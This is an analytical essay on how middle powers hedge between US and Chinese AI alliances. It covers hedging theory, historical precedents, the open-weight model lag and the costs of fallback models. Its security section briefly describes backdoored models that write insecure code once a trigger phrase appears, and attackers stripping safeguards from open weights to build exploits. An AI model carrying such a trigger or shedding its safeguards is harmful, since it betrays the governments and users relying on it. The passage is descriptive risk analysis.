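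Not even the company that builds a large AI model can fully explain how it reaches its answers, so regulators rely on tests, audits and certificates. The United States and China do not trust each other's checks. The argument is that a third country with a reputation for competence and fairness could provide checks that both accept, and that such a country becomes more valuable as models become harder to understand.

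Each of the three does this differently. South Korea delays commitments and keeps ties to both powers, so each has something to lose if it pushes too hard. Singapore practises what Tran calls selective alignment, working with different partners on different subjects. Much of South-East Asia's data passes through Singapore's cables and data centres, so its audit rules affect other countries too. India tries to change what governments argue about. As host of the G20 summit of major economies in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security towards development and inclusion, and later negotiations adopted some of that language.

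The evidence for brokerage is weak. Tran chose three states that seemed well placed to mediate, so the study cannot show how often such states try and fail. It borrows terms from network theory but does not measure any actor's position in a network. It gives no example of Washington or Beijing accepting a third country's certificate in place of its own judgement. Tran also acknowledges that these states may gain influence without intending to, which would not count as hedging under Kuik's definition.

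All three have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, which makes them less convincing as neutral judges. Beijing has little reason to trust an inspector that has joined an American effort to protect technology from hostile powers. Singapore may be trying to keep its options open, because it says it is considering joining WAICO.

### Research ties point elsewhere

Researchers also choose partners. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied which countries' researchers work with American and Chinese colleagues, using almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them.

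Raw counts of joint papers would mislead, because large countries collaborate more with everyone. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each pair of countries with a randomised network in which every country kept roughly its actual number of partners and papers. They counted a tie as significant if it was much stronger than chance would produce.

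By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries between 2017 and 2021, and China with 17. The two powers have drifted apart since the 2000s. They publish more together than they used to, but the increase is smaller than expected given the growth in their output.

Among the 30 countries that publish most, the United Kingdom and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States. These shifts show the direction each country moved, not how close it ended up to either power. India and the United States, for example, still collaborated more than expected by chance after their ties weakened.

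Neither threat nor patronage can explain the last group. Taiwan has more to fear from Beijing than anyone, and South Korea and Poland rely on American protection. Their researchers probably chose colleagues for reasons such as expertise, funding and shared training, while their governments chose allies for different reasons. Research ties are therefore a poor guide to a state's alignment. They may be a better guide to its fallback options, because scientists who already work with both powers would find it easier to switch between their technologies. The study's AI papers also end in 2021, before Washington imposed its main restrictions on chip exports to China, so the pattern may have changed since.

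### Telling the theories apart

Many of the best-known cases do not show which theory is right. Japan and Australia banned Huawei and helped to found Pax Silica, but theories based on threat, patronage and profit all predict those choices. The United Kingdom's choice is slightly more informative because the country is far from China, which makes patronage or profit a more likely motive than fear of invasion, but it does not show which of those two explains the choice.

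Vietnam is harder to classify because its policy has shifted. It has a territorial dispute with China and had restricted Huawei by 2021, as balance-of-threat theory predicts. But Reuters reported in November 2025 that Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, had won several 5G equipment contracts there that year, and Vietnam joined WAICO in July 2026. The territorial dispute was still unresolved, so threat alone does not explain the change. Vietnam may be hedging by reassuring a neighbour it still distrusts, or it may simply want cheap equipment and membership of a new organisation. Its actions so far fit both explanations.

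The evidence that states in general are hedging is weaker than the number of states that talk about it suggests. Mari Pangestu, an economic adviser to the Indonesian government, said that Indonesia "should be able to be part of both" groups and choose the best system. Almost every government would share that preference if it could join both without giving anything up. By Lim and Cooper's standard, joining a group is weak evidence of hedging when the state gives up nothing to do so.

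Patronage explained states' choices well in 5G, where Washington's main lever was protection, but it explains less in AI. It cannot account for the change in the Gulf or for Kazakhstan's place in Pax Silica. Profit explains both, along with much of what Oman and Saudi Arabia have done. The Huawei study was least able to detect this motive because so little American technology was on offer.

Singapore could provide a clearer test of hedging. It has American data centres, close defence ties with Washington and a seat in the innermost group of Pax Silica. Joining WAICO might put all of these at risk, so a state that cared only about profit or protection would stay out. If Singapore joined, it would be risking those benefits to keep a second option, which no state has clearly done so far.

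## Will the United States and China let other states hedge?

Singapore can apply to join WAICO, but Washington would decide whether it could stay in Pax Silica afterwards. Hedging depends partly on how the rival powers respond, since either can punish a state for its ties with the other. Researchers have mostly studied why governments try to hedge, and much less often when the rival powers let them.

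### When do governments try to hedge?

Kuik (2024), in *Explaining Hedging*, argues that states hedge when they are unsure both whether any country poses an immediate threat to them and whether they have a patron that will reliably support them. States that are sure about either one make a clearer choice.

| | Sure of a reliable patron | Unsure of a patron |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure of an immediate threat** | Balancing | Bandwagoning for safety |
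| **No clear, immediate threat** | Bandwagoning for profit | Hedging |

Malaysia turned to hedging after its patron withdrew. Since independence in 1957 it had relied on a defence agreement with Britain, which defended it when Indonesia began a low-intensity conflict in 1963. In 1968 Britain decided to withdraw its forces from east of Suez, and a year later the United States announced that it would reduce its own role in Asia. In 1971 a looser arrangement, whose members promise only to consult one another, replaced the alliance, and Malaysia has avoided alliances ever since.

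The American cut-off of June 2026 could have a similar effect in AI, because it made American supply less certain without making China more or less threatening. For a state like Brazil, which neither power threatens, Kuik's prediction would change from bandwagoning for profit to hedging. For Japan, which fears China, the same loss of confidence would change the prediction to giving in to Beijing. That is implausible, because Japan may doubt its supply of American models and still trust the American military alliance. The table therefore works better if we apply it to AI and defence separately.

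Domestic politics affects how a state hedges. Rulers choose the mix of ties that best helps them justify their rule, which may mean giving up some security for growth or some growth for independence. Kuik concludes in *Theorizing Hedging* that outside conditions largely explain when states start and stop hedging, while domestic factors explain whether they hedge heavily or lightly. In AI, the EU and the United Arab Emirates both want American technology, but they have promised different things at home. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, but one of its representatives told Axios soon afterwards that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". An Emirati minister described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

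### Why has hedging failed?

Korolev, in *When Hedging Fails* (2025), compares five states that tried to hedge between great powers. A hedge succeeds, by this account, if the state keeps its territory and its freedom to act. Three variables affect the result:

- **Structural uncertainty** is how unclear the balance of power and the rivals' intentions are. It falls when one power builds military ties with the other's neighbours, and hedging then becomes harder.
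- **A protective option** is a partner or institution that will help if the hedge fails.
- **Prudence** is how well leaders judge the other two. Prudent leaders try to limit their risks, while imprudent ones try to get as much as possible from both sides.

A government can misjudge its protectors without much harm while the rivalry is mild, but the same mistake becomes very damaging once the rivals start to demand loyalty.

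| State | Rivalry around it | Protector | Leaders' judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, to 2008 | Open | None when war came | Poor | Lost territory and autonomy |
| Ukraine, to 2014 | Open | None when Russia seized territory | Poor | Lost territory and autonomy |
| Philippines | Hardening | United States | Good | Partial success, with more dependence on Washington |
| Vietnam | Hardening | Unclear | Good | Success, despite a worsening territorial dispute |
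| Malaysia | Hardening | Unclear | Good | Success |

Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, made his first state visit to Moscow and spoke of Russia as a partner. He also sent more than 2,000 soldiers to support the Americans in Iraq and sought NATO membership. In May 2008 the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, asked the speaker of Georgia's parliament to warn Saakashvili that the United States would not fight Russia for Georgia. His friends in Washington sent more encouraging messages, and he seems to have believed them. In August Georgian forces attacked the capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region that Russia supported, and Russia invaded. The United States and its NATO allies neither fought nor imposed economic sanctions.

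Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, wanted a trade and political agreement with the EU as well as the benefits of a Russian-led customs union. By the end of 2012, the EU and Russia had each told him he could not have both. He kept negotiating with each, hoping to get a better offer from the other. Russia restricted Ukrainian imports and then offered $15 billion in credits and cheaper gas. Yanukovych put the cost of Russian retaliation at $160 billion, which the EU declined to cover. A week before the planned signing in November 2013, his government suspended the EU agreement. Mass protests followed, he lost power, and Russia annexed Crimea.

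The South-East Asian governments were more careful. The Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, doubted that the American defence treaty covered the South China Sea. He suspended joint patrols and major exercises there to avoid provoking China and to improve economic and diplomatic ties with it. In 2019 Washington said explicitly that an attack on Philippine forces in those waters would trigger the treaty. Duterte's successor has since moved from hedging towards balancing against China. Malaysia denied that it would let American spy planes fly from one of its bases. Vietnam limited its navy to "exchange activities" with the American navy instead of exercises, and cultivated Russia as a partner China would accept.

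Korolev calls these cases plausibility probes rather than rigorous tests, and they cannot show how much prudence mattered. The two states with imprudent leaders also faced the more intense rivalry, so either factor could explain their losses. Knowing that the leaders failed also makes it easy to call them imprudent. Georgia is a doubtful example of hedging because it had plainly sided with the United States by 2008. The results for Vietnam and Malaysia do suggest that a state can hedge without a sure protector while the rivalry remains limited.

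Yanukovych's problem is the closest precedent for the one Pax Silica members may face, because Russia and the EU each made their offer exclusive. But a customs union sets common tariffs for all its members, so Ukraine could not have joined Russia's and also negotiated its own tariffs with the EU. The published terms of Pax Silica and WAICO contain no such conflict. Only a government's decision would keep a state from joining both, and that government could make an exception.

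Georgia's mistake is easier to repeat in AI. Pax Silica's members promise only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology. A government could mistake this for a guarantee because its relations with Washington are warm and officials visit often.

### Why do great powers sometimes tolerate hedging?

Korolev expects hedging to become more difficult as rivalry intensifies. Some scholars expect the opposite for "high-value" hedgers, meaning states whose location or strength could decide a war between the great powers. Pressing such a state to take sides may drive it to the rival, which would be a disaster, so both powers settle for their second-best outcome, in which neither has the state as an ally.

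Suppose Washington would gain 10 points by winning over a neutral state and lose 40 if the state sided with Beijing. Letting the state hedge then makes sense unless pressing it to choose is more than four times as likely to win it over as to drive it away.

The two powers have to calm different fears in a hedging state. The state doubts that the established power will stay to protect it, so the established power offers weapons, training and visits by its forces. The state also worries about what the rising power intends, so the rising power shows restraint and offers trade.

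Before the First World War, Britain and Germany both wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral. A neutral Netherlands would guard the flank of Germany's planned march into France and let Germany import goods during a British blockade. Britain feared that Germany would occupy the country and use its ports if the Dutch gave up neutrality. The Dutch government was so determined not to take sides that it did not answer when its chief of staff asked which country was the most likely enemy. Both powers largely respected Dutch neutrality throughout the war, although in 1917 Germany forced the Dutch to let trains carry materials for its trenches in Belgium.

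Singapore is the modern example. It overlooks the Strait of Malacca, through which nearly 80% of China's crude oil imports passed in 2016. American aircraft carriers use its naval base, but the United States does not insist on a permanent base of its own. China holds joint naval exercises with Singapore and updated their trade agreement in 2018. It also put pressure on Singapore in November 2016 by seizing nine of its armoured vehicles in Hong Kong on their way home from training in Taiwan. It returned them two months later.

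Great powers do not always let a valuable state hedge, though. Belgium was also neutral and strategically placed in 1914, and Germany invaded it because the best route into France ran through it. Ukraine mattered a lot to both Russia and the EU, yet each demanded that it choose between them. The Netherlands was safer because both sides gained more from its neutrality than they expected to gain by fighting over it. So a state is more likely to be able to hedge if both powers benefit from its neutrality.

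The argument also covers only military non-alignment, mostly in peacetime, by states that see a possible danger rather than an immediate one. The Netherlands and Singapore are both unusually valuable, so comparing them cannot show that less valuable states fare worse. It is still unclear whether controlling minerals or data centres brings a state the same indulgence as controlling a strait.

### What does each power want from the AI race?

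Leicht's 2025 essay for AI Frontiers compares three aims that a leading power might have, and each leaves hedgers a different amount of room.

A power that seeks military victory will share its best models and chips only with states that are hard to replace and can prevent leaks, for example by running secure data centres and enforcing export controls. A hedger is poorly placed to prevent leaks because the technology could leak through its ties with the rival.

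A power that seeks **market share** can tolerate a customer that also buys from its rival, as an oil exporter does. Hedgers then mainly need money, which they can earn by supplying the AI industry or by using AI well in their own industries. Leicht thinks this could be the most stable of the possible worlds, with fairly equal access to AI.

A power that wants a **sphere of influence** also sells, but on political conditions. It offers access in return for resources, factories or loyalty. It tries to shut its rival out of the market and prevent other states from hedging.

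The United States and China may have different aims. If the United States restricts its best models while China sells slightly weaker ones cheaply, other states must choose between expensive access to the best models and cheaper access to the weaker ones. A state that chooses the cheaper models could regret it if the restricted ones suddenly become important for its security.

Technical progress affects which aim makes sense for a leading state. Restricting access to models achieves little if rivals can copy them within months, and threats to withhold chips are less effective if chips become plentiful. If AI proves more useful for economic growth than for war, a leading state gains more by spreading it among its allies.

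The United States has pursued all three aims within a single year. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models restricted access for security reasons, while the export programme promotes American packages abroad. Pax Silica fits the third aim best. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* quotes Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of it, as telling Politico that partners could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's overseas infrastructure programme, by denying China the chance to buy ports and transport routes.

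### Washington's threat of exclusion

The clearest American threat against hedging is in a draft State Department letter, which Martina described for Reuters on 14 August 2026 in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Officials had addressed the letter to the 35 governments that signed the June statement on AI policy, some of which do not belong to Pax Silica.

The draft tells governments that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. An unnamed official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan had caused particular alarm by joining both groups.

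The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. It is therefore evidence of what some officials wanted in August, not of a rule in force. The State Department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

Even if Washington sent the letter unchanged, the wording would allow exceptions. The letter does not mention China and rules out only initiatives whose expectations conflict with American ones. WAICO's published aims are so general that Kazakhstan could argue there is no conflict, and American officials could accept that argument if they wanted Kazakh minerals badly enough.

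The quoted restriction also applies only to membership of groups, not to purchases. A Pax Silica member that left WAICO would give up a diplomatic hedge, but it could keep a technical one by continuing to run Chinese open-weight models in its ministries. Conditions in chip export licences would be a stronger tool, because Washington could make each delivery depend on which other suppliers the buyer used. Leicht cites the Biden administration's abandoned three-tier system as an example of using licences to build alliances.

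A member expelled from Pax Silica would lose access to shared investment projects. Governments that have signed only the June statement would lose less, since it commits them to little more than a "shared vision". Washington's threat would be stronger if exclusion also meant losing chips, but the quoted passages do not include that penalty.

The political commentator Ian Bremmer supports Pax Silica but doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between the two powers. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he says many governments already fear depending on the United States and may not want to rely on policies that could change with the president. By Kuik's reasoning, an ultimatum could even encourage hedging if it made the United States look like a less reliable patron. The Emirati minister made a milder complaint to Axios, asking Washington to design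 technology controls with its partners instead of imposing them.

Washington could also reward loyalty. A bipartisan Senate bill would create a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad*. At the cost per chip in Leicht's frontier plan, that would pay for data centres with about 5,000 advanced chips, less than a fifth of the number Japan's Noetra project plans to use. The fund could persuade a state to make a small purchase from an American supplier, but it is unlikely to make a valuable hedger stop hedging, and such a state could take the money and hedge anyway.

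### Is China more tolerant?

China presents itself as the power that does not force other states to choose. Its embassy in Washington responded to the draft letter by objecting to the politicisation of technology. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, contrasts American coercion with a Chinese approach based on openness and shared development. WAICO's published aims do not require members to refuse American technology.

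Letting other states hedge suits China's present position. China has few chips to export, so if it demanded exclusivity, most states would lose more by accepting than by refusing. It also gains when states use both countries' technology, because many of them would otherwise use only America's. Exclusive deals would become more attractive to China if it had plenty of chips to export.

Beijing's conduct outside AI gives little reason to think it tolerates hedging on principle. After an international tribunal ruled in 2016 against China's claims in the South China Sea, Beijing offered the Philippines large benefits to drop the matter and warned of serious consequences if Manila used the ruling against China. Korolev compares this to the choice Russia gave Ukraine.

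China may also become less open with its models. In July 2025 Leicht judged that China was too far behind in chips and models to restrict its exports effectively. By August 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to Reuters. Hedging states would keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded but could lose their best alternative to the newest American models, even if China never asked them to take its side.

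### Would an agreement between the two help?

The US–China talks on AI in late 2026 would make it easier for other states to hedge if they eased the rivalry, because each power would have less to fear from a third state's ties with the other. A shared approach to testing models could also help, because a country using both powers' systems would no longer have to satisfy two incompatible sets of rules.

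An agreement limited to military uses or accidents would do much less, since the two countries could keep competing for customers, minerals and data-centre sites. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, suggests this competition is continuing alongside the talks.

Closer relations between great powers can also harm the states between them. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that in effect left the Baltic to the Germans. This was bad for Denmark, which was trying to stay neutral and had hoped for British support. Similarly, Washington offered to "reset" its relations with Moscow soon after the war in Georgia.

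The United States and China might agree to stop releasing their most capable AI models openly because terrorists or criminals could misuse them. That might make the world safer, but it would deprive other states of the models that are hardest for a supplier to take back. Hedging states do best when the two powers compete to sell to them without treating every purchase as a test of loyalty.

### Which states are valuable enough?

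A power is most likely to tolerate a state's hedging if it would lose something important by driving that state away, and if the state could plausibly leave. The table applies these two conditions to several states. Its last column is a judgement, not a record of official policy.

| State | What a power could lose | Could it move to the other side? | Likely response to hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
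| Singapore | A port and data hub on a vital strait | Partly, since it has close ties with both | Tolerance from both powers |
| Kazakhstan | Minerals and cheap electricity | Yes, towards China | American complaints, then perhaps a quiet exception |
| India | A huge market and a counterweight to China | Unlikely to join China, but it could leave Pax Silica | American tolerance |
| United Arab Emirates | Capital and energy for data centres | With difficulty, because it relies on American chips | American tolerance of small steps |
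| Netherlands | Essential lithography machines | Very unlikely | American pressure |
| A small, poor state | Little | Perhaps, but few would notice | Neglect, or a standard refusal |

The Netherlands makes machines that the United States badly needs, but it could hardly change sides because it depends on American protection. Kazakhstan has less to offer but could more easily turn to China.

Small states usually have neither advantage. Washington would lose almost nothing by expelling one from Pax Silica, and the expulsion would warn larger members that the rule was serious. A small government also has few diplomats to negotiate an exemption. The eight states studied in *The Hedgers* are all either large or rich in energy, apart from Vietnam, which has about 100 million people and borders China.

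Unimportant states have some protection when they hedge, because the two powers may not bother to object. Togo, for example, joined WAICO without attracting much attention. But a state that both powers ignore is also unlikely to get scarce chips from either.

Small states can gain some bargaining power by acting together. Korolev calls ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, a "quasi-protective option", because its members use it to deal with China jointly and to draw in other powers. ASEAN's members are already divided between the two AI groups, with Singapore in Pax Silica and Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei in WAICO. If they all declared that a country may belong to both, Washington could no longer punish one small member as a warning to others without challenging the whole region. But they would have to hold that position even if Washington offered one of them a better deal to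 abandon it.

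## What does a usable second option require, and when is it worth the cost?

Even if both powers let a state hedge, its fallback has to work on the day it loses its main supplier. Whether the fallback works depends first on how good the alternatives to the best American models are and how long they stay good.

### Four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sort possible futures by how fast the best AI models improve and by the "frontier premium", their term for the advantage of the best models over cheap ones. This gives four scenarios, each with its own best strategy.

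| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Adopt for Advantage, cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones and stay useful for years. A state gains most by using AI in its firms and ministries before other states do. Hedging is easy because a ministry that loses access to one model can switch to another of about the same quality.

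Cheap models are also good in Transform or Die, but they improve so fast that firms have to keep reorganising around them. The main danger is being slow to use AI. Hedging still works as long as the state keeps updating its fallback, since a copy from last year would be far behind.

In Tiered Access, the best models are much better than the rest and their owners decide who gets which version. Slow progress leaves time to negotiate for a higher tier. A hedger could do its everyday work with cheap models, but it would have no substitute for the best ones and might get a lower tier because of its ties to the rival.

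Chokepoint World is the hardest scenario for hedgers. It could arise if more computing power kept producing large improvements, American companies stopped rivals from learning from their models' answers, and Washington kept enforcing its chip controls. The United States would then have the motive and the means to restrict its best models. A second supplier would be little help, because no other supplier's models would be nearly as good. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest some middle powers should look for a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

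The two variables are connected because heavy spending on computing power can both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The world can also move from one scenario to another.

### How far behind are the alternatives?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best public models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index of general ability.

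The lag is longer for some specific skills. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model matched one Anthropic had released in June.

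| Skill | Measured by | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, December 2026 | AISI | About 5 months |
| Computer security, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in results. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. British and American government evaluators tested its hacking skills in July with tasks such as turning a known flaw into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3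 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

Results also depend on who sets the test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. But CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since finding a flaw is usually easier than exploiting it.

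Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on tests with secret questions.

For ordinary work, open-weight models are already useful substitutes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They also report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, now processes twice as much text per day as OpenAI's developer service did at the end of March. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models close to the best are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, in industries such as manufacturing,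 healthcare and shipping, though some military uses may need the best.

A country can therefore be in two of Carnegie's scenarios at once. Its tax office can work with a three-month-old model, so it is in Transform or Die, while its cyber-defence agency is closer to Chokepoint World.

### Is the gap growing?

Measured in months, the gap is not clearly growing. On Raschka's index, the leading open-weight models were 71 days behind at release in 2024 (Llama 3.1), 130 in January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1), 95 in July 2026 (Kimi K3) and 64 in November 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro). Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap in computer security at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025, and in December found it broadly unchanged.

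The gap also grows as time passes between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, as Beijing may require for some of them, a stored copy of K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind a year from now.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. The four-month lag reported by Epoch AI equaled eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If American models started improving twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 16 points.

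Unreleased models make the true gap larger than these figures. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a handful of American firms officially had a two-month head start with the most capable model in May 2026. A later executive order gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. If American firms have a two-month head start on top of the 93 days, a foreign competitor using Kimi K3.1 Pro is about five months behind them.

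That larger gap matters for a state that competes with American firms or has to defend itself against the American military. It matters less for judging a fallback, because a cut-off takes away only the models the state had been allowed to use.

Secrecy could also slow the followers down. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and this is difficult if the stronger model is not on sale. Researchers at one of the security companies suspected that GLM-5.2 had learned from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in this way, though GLM-5.2's developer did not respond to Axios. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) calls the repeated catching up a "rubber-band dynamic" and expects its future to depend on whether American companies can protect their best models from cheaper imitation.

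### Stored models and the chips to run them

The cheapest precaution is to download every good open-weight model on release. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. A stored copy protects against a supplier that withdraws its service or stops publishing. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open-source models much safer than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but still a form of dependence, since the next version has to come from abroad.

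The stored model can be American. Amazon has published Ergo's weights, so Washington cannot take them back from anyone who has downloaded them. A state that fears an American cut-off could therefore prepare for one without using Chinese technology. Its model would be three months further behind, but Washington would have little reason to object. This would provide much of the same protection as hedging, but it does not meet Kuik's definition because none of it displeases the United States.

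Running a model costs far more than storing it. Kimi K3 needs at least 14 processors with about 200 gigabytes of memory each. Suppose Tarvia keeps 750 of these processors at home, enough to run about 50 copies of the model. They would cost about $70–75 million at the price per processor in Leicht's frontier plan, which includes the data centre. Spread over five years, with electricity added, that comes to about $15 million a year.

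Chips held at home protect Tarvia if it loses access to rented cloud computing, but it could not buy more during a long export ban, when more offices would need them. Fifty copies of a model might serve officials who ask occasional questions, but automated systems that work all day could quickly use up the capacity. The cost is easier to justify if the chips do useful work in normal times, such as university research that can stop at an hour's notice.

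Smaller models are a cheaper option for some services. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less. A rural clinic could run one on a single computer and keep using it even if a cut-off also took down its internet connection.

### Being ready to switch

A fallback also has to start quickly. The American cut-off of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks for Fable's users, so a replacement that took a month to set up would have been ready only after access returned.

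Software is easier to move between models than between chips. A government can route all its requests through a common interface and change the model behind it without rewriting each application. It still has to test the replacement, because two models can respond differently to the same instruction. A tax office might keep several hundred old cases with known answers and run every candidate model on them. Most of the cost is the engineers' time.

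Chatham House recommends requiring this kind of compatibility in government contracts, because lock-in can build up unnoticed. It also advises setting money aside for a switch and negotiating with alternative suppliers in advance.

Software that runs on both American and Chinese processors would protect against losing either source of chips. Engineers would have to adapt it to both and test every update twice, and it would probably run more slowly than software tuned for one. The protection is also worth little for now, because China has so few chips to sell. A small test system is probably enough, and it would keep engineers in practice in case Chinese supply grows.

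A usable second option requires staff who know more than one system. Stanford FSI finds that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. Fifty engineers at $100,000 each would cost Tarvia $5 million a year, less than the cost of the processors, but private companies can hire them away. Their skills also fade without practice, so some services should occasionally run on the fallback for a day.

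### Security risks of mixing suppliers

Every additional supplier gives attackers another way in, because each connected service needs passwords and access to data. A government with three suppliers has to check and update three sets of software, and it may not have enough specialists to do that well.

A Chinese model running on a government's own machines need not send data to its maker. But someone could have trained it to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input and then write insecure code, and nobody can yet reliably find such a trigger by inspecting the model's parameters. American models carry the same risk. Tarvia can reduce the danger by keeping the fallback model on a separate network and checking the code it writes, but the model would then lack access to the ministry's files and could do less of the ministry's work.

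Open-weight models also help attackers, who can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A state faces this danger whether or not it uses such models. During a cut-off, its defenders might have no better tools than ordinary criminals.

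Chatham House warns that buying from American, Chinese and European companies can make all three suspicious about security, especially in defence and critical infrastructure. It suggests building real independence in those areas and accepting dependence elsewhere. That would keep Chinese products out of the systems that worry Washington most, but it is the most expensive kind of independence.

### Assets that others need

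Staff, chips and stored models reduce the damage if a supplier cuts a state off. Holding assets that the supplier needs makes a cut-off less likely. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider positions at supply-chain chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

Such assets take a long time to build and are easy to lose. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, well before anyone knew how much AI would need them. The United Kingdom had one of the most promising AI companies, DeepMind, and let Google buy it in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House calls this a major strategic loss and recommends that governments review foreign purchases of AI companies and have the power to block them. Blocking sales also has a cost, because investors pay less for companies they may not be able to sell.

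Being a large customer might also offer some protection. Forethought argues that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more it costs AI companies to cut them off. But heavier use also increases what the customer would lose in a cut-off. If Tarvia doubled its dependence, the chance of a cut-off would have to fall by more than half for Tarvia to be better off. That seems unlikely when the decision is made by a government that does not bear the company's losses.

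### When does a hedge pay for itself?

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance that Tarvia's main supplier cuts it off in a given year, and *L* the loss if it has no fallback. Its expected loss is then *pL*. A hedge avoids a share *q* of the loss and costs *h* a year. It also annoys the supplier, which raises the chance of a cut-off by *d*. Hedging pays if

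*pL* − (*p* + *d*)(1 − *q*)*L* > *h*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.10, *d* is 0.05, *L* is $600 million and *h* is $20 million a year, which pays for the 750 processors and 50 engineers described above. Without a hedge, Tarvia's expected loss is $60 million. If the fallback avoids 70% of the damage, the expected loss falls to $27 million, so hedging gains $33 million before its cost and $13 million after it. If the fallback avoids only 30%, the expected loss rises to $63 million, so hedging loses $3 million even before its cost is counted.

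At these values, the fallback has to prevent at least 56% of the damage to be worth its cost. Even if it were free, it would have to prevent more than a third of the damage to make up for the added risk.

The next table keeps *q* at 0.7 and changes one other number at a time.

| Change | Gain before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Chance of a cut-off is 2% instead of 10% | −0.1 | −2.1 |
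| Chance of a cut-off is 20% | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Hedging does not annoy the supplier | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Hedging adds 15 percentage points of risk instead of 5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A state that trusts its supplier does better not to hedge if hedging might offend that supplier. Washington can therefore discourage hedging either by being a reliable supplier or by punishing hedgers. Punishment works less well against a state with a good fallback. With a fallback of *q* = 0.7, hedging stops being worthwhile once it adds about 12 percentage points of risk, but at *q* = 0.9 it would have to add more than 56 points.

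By the same formula, a fallback that antagonizes no one can prevent less damage and still be worth as much. If an American open-weight model such as Ergo added no risk, it would have to avoid only 55% of the damage to match a Chinese model that avoids 70%.

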